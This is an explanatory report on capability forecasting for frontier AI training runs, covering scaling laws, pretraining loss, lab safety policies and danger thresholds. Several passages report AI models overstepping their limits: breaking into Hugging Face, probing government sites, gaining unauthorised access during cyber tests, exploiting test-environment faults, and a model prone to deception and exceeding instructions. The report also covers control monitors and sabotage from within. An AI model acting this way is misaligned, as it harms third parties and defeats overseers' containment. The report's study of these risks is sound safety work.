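# How precise AI capability forecasts must be to justify continuing a training run

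## The claim that predictable scaling gives warning of danger

Capability forecasting means estimating how well an AI model will perform before its developer has finished training it. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, these forecasts rely on a pattern that researchers had documented by 2020. As a developer uses more computation for training, one basic measure of the model's quality improves along a smooth curve, and the curve for small models often continues through much larger ones. Companies use the curve to judge whether an expensive model is worth building. Some people also conclude that a developer who can forecast a model's ability will foresee a dangerous ability, such as giving competent help with a biological weapon, and can stop training before the model has it.

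### Training and pretraining loss

A training run is the whole process of producing a model, and it has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and code. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure. The model starts with random internal settings. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the settings to make the passage's actual next token more probable. Post-training is everything after that, mainly reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks.

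Post-training has become more important relative to pretraining since the first public forecasts. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced its model GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote that the model's capabilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining, and that post-training did not improve its exam results. By December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, described reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. This is a large limitation, because the forecast does not cover what the model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards.

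Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training, taken before any post-training. Researchers look up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next and convert it into a "surprisal" of −log₂ p bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, a token at one eighth costs 3 bits, and a token that the model was certain of costs nothing. The loss is the average over all T tokens in the test text:

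loss = (1/T) × Σ −log₂ p(token | the tokens before it)

The loss over the two tokens just mentioned, at 1 and 3 bits, would be 2 bits, and a lower loss is better. Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity, usually with natural logarithms instead of base 2. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, since predictable text takes fewer bits to store, so OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes training a language model as training a compressor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that progress on this number is the key to understanding how AI as a whole is advancing.

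### Extending a curve from small models to a large one

A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's loss to the resources used to train it, namely the size of the model, the amount of data and the length of training. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) likens these resources to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. Loss falls steadily if the developer increases all three together, but it falls less if any one is in short supply. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the loss follows a nearly straight line over several orders of magnitude.

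The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records how OpenAI put this to use. Its staff trained a set of small models by the method they intended for GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They measured each small model's final loss on code from the company's own codebase, which they had kept out of the training data, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the computation spent and L the final loss. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer spent, because no predictor can foresee every word of a text. The other two constants, a and b, describe the part that shrinks, and b is negative. With all three fixed by the small runs, the staff could put in the computation planned for GPT-4 and read off its loss. Take some invented values: c is 0.5, b is −0.1, and a small model has a loss of 1.3. Of that loss 0.8 can still shrink,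 a thousandfold increase in computation roughly halves it, and the forecast for the large model is 0.9. OpenAI made its real forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without looking at partial results, and the forecast proved accurate.

People care about what a model can do rather than its loss, so OpenAI also tried the method on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The average logarithm of the pass rate followed a similar power law, which OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, so the relation covered only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in many attempts, a restriction that matters for safety. OpenAI also excluded the fifteen hardest problems when it registered its predictions.

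### Why a smooth average can hide sudden gains

Loss is an average over all the test text, and any one ability affects very little of that text. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the seasonal average. Suppose one token in every 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and a new model's loss on those tokens falls from 10 bits, a hopeless guess, to zero. The model has gone from useless at addition to perfect, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0001 bits per token, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

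Real models have behaved much like this. The versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version reached 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version reached 80%. Ganguli and colleagues found the same pattern in Gopher, a DeepMind model, on a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

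Part of the unevenness comes from the way tests award marks. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model places on the wrong options. Loss depends only on the probability of the true continuation, while the mark depends on whether the right option is more probable than every wrong one. A model can raise the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30% and still lose the mark if the probability of a wrong answer has risen to 40%.

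Other evidence makes the GPT-3 figures less striking. An ability may seem to jump only because researchers have measured few models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that when many models are plotted, some supposedly sudden abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve, which the researchers could predict from small models alone. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, on tasks that require a series of actions. But an S-curve can be steep. If an ability climbs from nearly nothing to nearly complete over a tenfold increase in computation, and a developer's next model uses twenty times as much as the last, the whole climb can fall between the two models. The smoothness of the curve then helps only someone who has trained models in between.

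### The argument for advance warning

The optimistic case has four steps.

1. Capability rises smoothly with the scale of training.
2. Developers can measure the curve on smaller models and extend it to the next one.
3. Danger begins at a known place on the curve.
4. Developers can therefore see a model approaching that place, and stop in time.

Its supporters seldom state the whole chain. They defend parts of it, and some parts have much better defenders than others.

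The idea that capabilities grow smoothly has the most explicit support. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long paper from Google DeepMind, adopts an "approximate continuity assumption" that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps. It does so partly because large discontinuous jumps are rare across technologies in general. If there are no jumps, DeepMind's safety methods do not have to withstand arbitrarily capable systems, and the company can prepare for the range of ability that ordinary scaling will bring next. The paper cautions that foresight is still needed, and that growth is smooth relative to the inputs, not to calendar time. If AI begins to speed up AI research, the inputs could grow fast enough to produce a large jump in a short time. A single training run raises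 the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because a developer who multiplies the inputs between one model and the next can produce a large increase in capability in one step, even if capability grows smoothly with the inputs.

The classic source on measurement is OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*. It says that knowing something about a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment, and adds, "We believe that accurately predicting future capabilities is important for safety." The company planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before training each large model, and hoped the rest of the field would do the same. In the public announcement, OpenAI went further and called the ability to predict and prepare for future capabilities increasingly far ahead "critical for safety".

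A related argument relies less on scaling curves than on experience with earlier systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to picture human-level AI arriving in a single transformative moment, but now sees a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, it argues, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the document when it appeared in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported his view that it tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage was writing about release, but forecasts made during training raise the same question about where the burden of proof lies. A forecast of no danger is evidence of safety only if the forecasting method would have predicted danger had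 there been any.

OpenAI restated the case in July 2026, after an awkward episode. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who were trying out a model built for long tasks saw it fail in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring, and then restored limited use. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". As an example of learning from one model to the next, this is a fair one. As support for advance warning it is weak, because the staff learned of the failures by using a model that already existed. (The failures were also unwanted actions rather than new abilities, so the episode bears on capability forecasts only by analogy.)

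The remaining claim, that danger lies at a known place on the curve, has little support. The closest is Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 that AI companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and that none of them cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a specified milestone. He wrote that further transformative capabilities should be expected at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but added in the same paragraph that he did not know what those capabilities would be and that developers might not be testing for them today. Davidmanheim (2026) reproduced the paragraph in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

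### The sceptical reply

Pachocki's post included a chart of OpenAI's pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, describes the chart as covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code, with loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss, as reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

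The objection is strong because it holds even if the scaling curve is perfectly smooth and developers can forecast the next model's loss to the third decimal place. A loss forecast doesn't specify what the model will be able to do. To predict that, developers need a second relation, between loss and performance on particular tasks, and they can fit it only to data from existing models. A new frontier model is expected, by design, to reach a lower loss than any earlier model. Developers must therefore extrapolate the second relation too, and an accurate loss forecast doesn't show that this extrapolation is accurate.

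Ganguli and colleagues had made the case in 2022, when the largest models were far weaker. In their account, large models have a predictable loss but unpredictable specific abilities. Predictable returns make it safer for companies to invest in bigger models, so development speeds up while its consequences stay hard to foresee. Their examples of sudden gains were harmless ones such as arithmetic, but they warned that harmful abilities absent from small models might emerge in large ones the same way. They also pointed out a problem that scaling curves cannot address. People can ask a language model almost anything, so an ability, or a whole field of competence, may stay unknown until somebody happens to supply the right input. For example, the makers of the game *AI Dungeon* adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players soon found that suitable prompts could get it to discuss any subject.

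Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, accept that loss extrapolates remarkably well, but point out that models with similar loss can differ sharply in what they can do. They add that on hard reasoning problems, small models and early checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through its run) may all score the same, which leaves a forecaster with no trend to extend. A dangerous ability is likely to present the same problem, since today's models are assumed mostly to lack it. Patel and colleagues propose having the model read an expert's written solution and measuring how well it predicts the expert's steps. This can detect progress while the score is still zero, but only on tasks that someone has already thought of and written a solution for.

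Extrapolating a trend can get even the direction of change wrong. On some tasks from a competition called the Inverse Scaling Prize, larger models did worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed the decline on one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, which the *GPT-4 Technical Report* cites as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. Anyone who had extended the trend from the smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to do worse than it did.

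Post-training widens the gap further, because pretraining loss does not measure its effects. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's chart that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, compares Anthropic's figures for three successive versions of its Claude Sonnet model. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's AECI, an index that combines many capability tests, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the improvement.

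The sceptical reply defeats the inference from loss to abilities, but it does not show that forecasts of a named test must fail, and sceptics do not always acknowledge this limit. Such forecasts succeeded in the case of GPT-4's programming performance and the S-curves of *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Forecasts can give no warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. When somebody has defined a dangerous ability and can measure it, the dispute is about how far off the forecasts tend to be and how much error is tolerable.

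### When a forecast supports continuing

A developer faces this question during a training run as well as before it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The purpose of a capability forecast in such a document is to give grounds for believing that the finished model will stay below the danger threshold, the capability level at which a model could cause severe harm unless stronger safeguards are in place.

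How precise the forecast has to be depends on the distance between the central forecast and the threshold, measured on the same scale. The forecast error is the actual result minus the forecast. If the model turns out weaker than forecast, the developer may have paused unnecessarily. An underprediction means the model is closer to the threshold than expected, and a large enough one puts the model over the threshold even though the forecast placed it below. The forecast also has to describe the model as it will be after post-training, so the error must include whatever reinforcement learning adds.

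A forecast therefore supports continuing the run only if it is below the threshold by more than the amount it could be too low. The closer the model is to the threshold, the more precise the forecast must be, and just below the threshold even an excellent forecast may not be precise enough. If the threshold is 100 points on some test and the forecast for the finished model is 90, the forecast supports continuing if it could be at most 5 points too low, but not if it could be 15 points too low.

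## What the decision to continue puts at risk, and what the rules require

An underprediction is dangerous only if the model can cause harm before testing reveals the error. If the model can't cause harm until customers have access, the developer can test the finished model and withhold it if it exceeds the danger threshold, losing a product launch. If the model can cause harm during training, a test before release comes too late. How precise the forecast must be also depends on what else the developer could do during the run, and what it would give up by doing so.

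### The choices during a run

A developer can continue as before, continue under stronger safeguards, test the model sooner than planned, pause, or stop for good.

Continuing as before has no immediate downside, but it depends on the forecast more than the other options do, because the existing safeguards suit a model below the threshold.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows how stronger safeguards can delay research and require more computation. By August 2026 one of the company's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, might have reached the highest danger threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own policy. The company further isolated its riskier training jobs from the internet and set up automated monitors that inspect a model's internal activity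 at every token. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run these models. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had also brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Security also requires staff. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), its published rules for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic expected that protecting a model from most thieves would occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

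Testing sooner takes staff time and can make the tests worse. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments after finding that the shorter one led to rushed work. But earlier testing allows training to proceed in smaller steps. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model tested just below a threshold, the executive responsible for the policy could reduce the amount of further training until stronger safeguards were ready.

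A pause delays a developer, and competitors may use that time. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026 on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller runs. In late September the company paused training again, as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It expected to have to pause again. Both pauses followed incidents in which models had done things nobody asked them to do, rather than capability forecasts. A pause also leaves some of the danger in place, because somebody could still steal the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from the company's servers.

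A developer that permanently stops a training run loses the money and time already spent on the model. The weights can still be stolen unless the developer deletes them, a step that Anthropic's 2025 policy reserved for a model the company could not secure any other way.

### Harm that a test before release can prevent

Some of the most widely discussed dangers come from how customers might use a model. A model might help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, but that person cannot use the model until the company releases it. Before release, the company can measure the finished model's ability directly, then add safeguards or withhold it. This is the best argument against requiring very precise forecasts, because a developer has little reason to predict an ability precisely if it can measure that ability before the harm becomes possible.

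The reply depends on companies acting on a bad result when a launch is close. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model scored poorly on alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI did not need a forecast to protect customers from the model.

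The case supports the reply only up to a point. The tests concerned the model's behaviour, not its abilities, so the case shows that OpenAI will act on a bad test result but not that its tests reliably detect dangerous capabilities. Jackson approved of the decision but objected to a private company making it. More important here, OpenAI had judged on 7 August, more than seven weeks before it cancelled the release, that Astra models might have critical cyberattack abilities. Astra models existed inside the company throughout that time, and the test that protected customers gave no protection against what might happen there.

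Anthropic's 2025 policy drew a similar line. Once a model reached a threshold that called for stronger protection, the company could continue training it as soon as the weights were secure against theft, even if the safeguards against misuse by customers were not ready. Anthropic said it worried less about theft when the danger was novices making weapons, because that danger requires many people to have access to an unguarded model. They are more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all kinds of refusals, than through a stolen copy. Anthropic's analysis therefore places most of the danger from this capability after release, so testing before release can still prevent it.

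### Harm that can come earlier

Theft is possible as soon as there is a checkpoint worth stealing. Safeguards on the company's website don't prevent misuse of a stolen model, because a thief can retrain it to remove its refusals. Anthropic's staff therefore had to assume that theft could happen and test versions of the model without refusals.

A model can also cause harm while the company is testing it or using it internally. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests before release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the test environment had remained connected to the internet after a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The company then ran automated monitors over the records of its recent internal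 evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, models had exploited various faults in how staff had configured the isolated test environments, but none of this compromised a system outside them.

These incidents show that things can go wrong before release, but they are weaker evidence that forecasts must be precise than they first appear. In September Anthropic judged that the models in the cybersecurity tests had kept to the exercises they were given, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never tried to hide what they did. But it also found that the model Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. The immediate faults were in containment and behaviour. Even with a perfect forecast of Mythos 5's abilities, the test environment would still have been connected to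 the internet. The remedies Anthropic lists also address containment and behaviour, and include a program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human.

Forecasts matter because developers match their safeguards to the abilities they think a model has. OpenAI at first required its new monitoring only for Astra's reinforcement learning and evaluations. It extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use only after concluding on 7 August that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. If staff underestimate a model, it runs under weaker controls than it needs until they discover the mistake through testing. If the model is capable enough to get past the isolation and monitoring, those tests also become less reliable.

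Faster AI research inside the company is the other harm that can occur without customers using the model. Staff can use a capable checkpoint for AI research long before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, warns that a large acceleration could bring new capabilities and risks faster than the company's oversight could identify them. Such an acceleration would also make forecasting harder, because extrapolating from past progress assumes that the conditions behind it will last. Anthropic, explaining its 2025 threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, said that the danger generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company from within and did not depend on theft. Withholding such a model from release would do little to reduce that danger.

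A developer therefore needs forecasts much more for theft, a model's actions inside the company, and faster research than for misuse by customers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model will cross a threshold before its next test. If the ability is dangerous only in customers' hands, the developer risks a delayed launch, but if the model could do harm inside the company, the developer risks running a dangerous model under safeguards designed for a weaker one.

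The developer can reduce that exposure without improving its forecasts by installing the stronger safeguards early. Anthropic expected to do this when it could not show that a model was close to a threshold but also could not rule out that the model had crossed it. An imprecise forecast then leads to extra spending and delay instead of putting safety at risk. This works only if someone has worked out what the stronger safeguards should be, and for the highest thresholds that often hasn't happened.

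### What became of Anthropic's commitment to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, required the company to show that a model was far enough below each danger threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Staff had to identify the most likely routes to serious harm, run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw those skills out. They also had to make "informal forecasts" of how much the results would rise before the next full assessment as a result of further training and better methods of drawing out ability. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then decided whether the case was good enough.

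The forecasts were a weak part of this showing, as Anthropic admitted in a footnote that said it would try to improve them "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments". Its first policy, in 2023, was more exact and called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it tested and the threshold. When Anthropic reviewed its compliance a year later, it found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. Staff could not confidently predict the size of a buffer with the techniques they had, so they had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

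The commitment to pause was firmer and left Anthropic little room for argument. It relied on a measurement instead of a forecast, and it applied when a model needed stronger security than the company could provide immediately. Anthropic then had to compare every model in pretraining with that one by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. If a new model equalled or exceeded the earlier one, Anthropic had to pause its training until the stronger security was in place. The rule had an obvious gap, since the comparison took place in pretraining and reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability afterwards.

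Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026. The company argued that the risk to society depends on all the leading developers. It said that if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the more responsible would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

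Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. It may also pause in other cases, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

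Anthropic no longer has to show that each model is far enough below a threshold before continuing. It must instead publish a risk report every three to six months explaining why the benefits of its models justify their risks. The forecasts that could now oblige it to delay are partly forecasts of what its competitors will build, which are presumably harder to make than forecasts of its own models. The company's reasoning about competitors is serious, and OpenAI's pauses do not refute it, since a delay of a few weeks is little evidence of what a pause of many months would do. Still, if Anthropic learns midway through a run that its forecast was much too low, its rules no longer require it to stop for that reason.

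### OpenAI's policy on models forecast to be critical

OpenAI gives forecasts a larger formal role. The *Preparedness Framework* sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. A High model must have strong safeguards against misuse before release, and suitable security during development. A Critical model needs safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The development requirement applies to models that have "reached or are forecasted to reach Critical capability", so a forecast alone can trigger it. OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

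The policy does not define some important terms. OpenAI does not say how probable it must be that a model will become Critical before that counts as "forecasted", how far ahead the forecast should look, or who should make it. The threshold could be 10% or 60%. OpenAI can end a halt once it has "specified" the safeguards, although elsewhere the policy requires that the safeguards on a Critical model actually reduce the risk sufficiently during development.

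OpenAI also requires less proof of itself than Anthropic did in version 2.2. If a model's automated test scores stay below levels fixed in advance, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical. The group can ask for deeper testing, and OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, but nobody has to show that the finished model will stay below Critical. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the other developer.

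In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the company might already have passed its own red lines. On 18 August, eleven days after its finding about Astra, OpenAI said that it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A model may therefore have become Critical before the rules for Critical models were ready, which forecasts are supposed to prevent.

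Many Astra jobs then stopped, but some training and testing continued under the strictest controls. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this satisfied the policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, had pointed out that OpenAI described its security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones, so there was no earlier list to check the new controls against.

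### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers safety margins and the timing of future capabilities, both of which the company policies leave vague. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter applies to the providers of the most advanced models, according to a statement by the chairs who drafted it (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

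The burden of proof is on the developer, which sorts each risk into tiers in advance and must judge the model against them before release. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, this assessment includes a safety margin, which the developer must quantify, taking into account gaps in its earlier tests and possible weaknesses in its safeguards. A framework drawn up under the Code's headings, in the collection of METR (2025), likewise commits the company to "appropriate safety margins" and to estimating when it may reach higher tiers, but the developer decides how large a margin is appropriate.

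These provisions help less during a training run than before release. The full assessment comes immediately before the model goes on the market, with lighter tests earlier, so it comes in time to stop misuse by customers but may come too late to prevent theft or harm inside the company. If a company expects to reach a higher tier in about a year, it knows when to have new safeguards ready, but not whether the model now in training will reach that tier sooner. Companies must nevertheless consider a wide range of harms. OpenAI's (2026) *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company meets the Code and a similar Californian law, covers severe harm from developing and storing a model as well as from releasing it.

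### The missing permitted error

A rule could set a permitted error, for example by requiring that the chance of the model crossing a danger threshold before its next full test be below 1%. A forecaster would then know how precise to be, and an outsider could check the forecast against the company's past errors. Neither version of Anthropic's policy contains such a figure, and neither does OpenAI's. The Code calls for a margin but lets the developer choose its size.

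This is true of the industry generally. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and found none that specified how much risk the company would accept in terms of both severity and probability. OpenAI came closer than most by putting rough numbers on severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars), but its policy did not specify how likely such harm would have to be before the company stopped. Most companies scored 25% or less on clear commitments to halt development. The best, including Anthropic, scored 50%, but Anthropic's score was based on a pause commitment that it has since removed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argued that the policy was not much of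 a commitment because OpenAI generally did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

There is a case for leaving the number out, because a company that wrote "1%" into its policy might only be pretending to know. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend thresholds with adequate margins for uncertainty, but they note that estimates of the risk of rare or new catastrophes involve debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range rather than a clear line. Still, a developer can use a broad range by planning for its pessimistic end. Leaving the number out would also make the policy harder to enforce. In California, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety policy, but Stelling and colleagues observe that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If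 a company has never stated how wrong its forecasts may be, a regulator would struggle to show that it had continued a run on an inadequate forecast.

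## How far current models are from the danger thresholds

A permitted forecast error is useful only to a developer that knows how far its model is from the threshold. Measuring that distance requires the forecast and the threshold to be numbers on the same scale. AI companies write their thresholds in words, so their staff must first turn those words into a test.

### Turning a written threshold into a test score

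Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Evaluators can't test this directly, because they can't give novices a model and wait to see whether they build a weapon. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it instead gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had the model with its safeguards removed. The average marks were about 25% without the model and 63% with it, a ratio of about 2.5, which served as the measure of "significantly help".

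That ratio is a rough measure of the danger. The test may exaggerate the danger, because a novice with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. It may also understate it, because a real attacker might have months instead of two days. The marking scheme gives credit for each correct step, although one mistake can make a whole plan useless. Somebody must also choose the ratio that counts as dangerous, and no experiment can settle that choice, because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how many more of them would succeed with a model's help.

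*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes two inferences needed to interpret a test result, one from the score to what the test measures and another from there to what people care about. If both links are weak, the result can still show which of two models is probably better, but not by how much, so it can't show how far a model is from a danger threshold.

Companies are more confident when a model fails a test than when it passes, because failing an easy test is good evidence that the model is below the danger threshold. For example, a model that cannot answer textbook questions about viruses will not guide a novice through making one. Passing an easy test doesn't show whether the model has reached the threshold. The developer then needs a harder test, which may not exist, or it can treat the model as over the threshold as a precaution. If it takes the precaution, it still doesn't know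 which side of the threshold the model is on, or how far away it is.

### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's 2025 framework resembles Anthropic's policy. A model reaches its High threshold if it gives novices with some relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the "critical capability level" for these weapons if it helps attackers with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm. Expected harm is closer to what matters than a novice's competence, but estimating it also requires guessing how many attackers there are.

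Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated models as over the lower threshold since 2025. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 that May because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed it. OpenAI did the same in July for ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice in this way. In November 2025, however, Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the critical level. That judgment covers only one model, and Google has good reason to expect its later models to be more capable.

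Any remaining distance at Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore to the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons and expert attackers. Tests for this threshold are harder to design because a novel weapon has no known recipe to check answers against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists, among its changes, an updated threshold for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. When a company changes a threshold, it has to measure the distance again, even if the model hasn't changed.

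### Cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, OpenAI's High threshold is a model that removes the bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Google DeepMind's threshold is again severe expected harm, here from high-impact attacks. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no formal cyberattack threshold, only a commitment to keep studying the danger, and the changes Anthropic listed in August 2026 did not add one. Anthropic nevertheless withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because the model had shown skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

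OpenAI began treating a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution. By August it had concluded that Astra might be Critical. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the company's critical level, but the model had reached the "alert threshold", a lower mark set to give warning before a model becomes dangerous.

Tests can measure the danger thresholds more directly in cybersecurity. A model can attack real software in an isolated network, so testers can see whether the attack works instead of grading a written plan. But test networks often lack human defenders, and a threshold that refers to "many hardened systems" covers more targets than anyone is likely to test. The break-in at Hugging Face removed some doubt about whether an OpenAI model could succeed outside a test, but it involved only one company's systems, which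 is still some way short of showing that a model could breach many critical ones.

### What counts as automated AI research

AI research is the domain with the most public evidence about how close a company's models are to its thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold is a model that improves on how its researchers worked in 2024 by as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would. Its Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind has one level for AI use that substantially accelerates AI progress beyond historical rates, and another for a model that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

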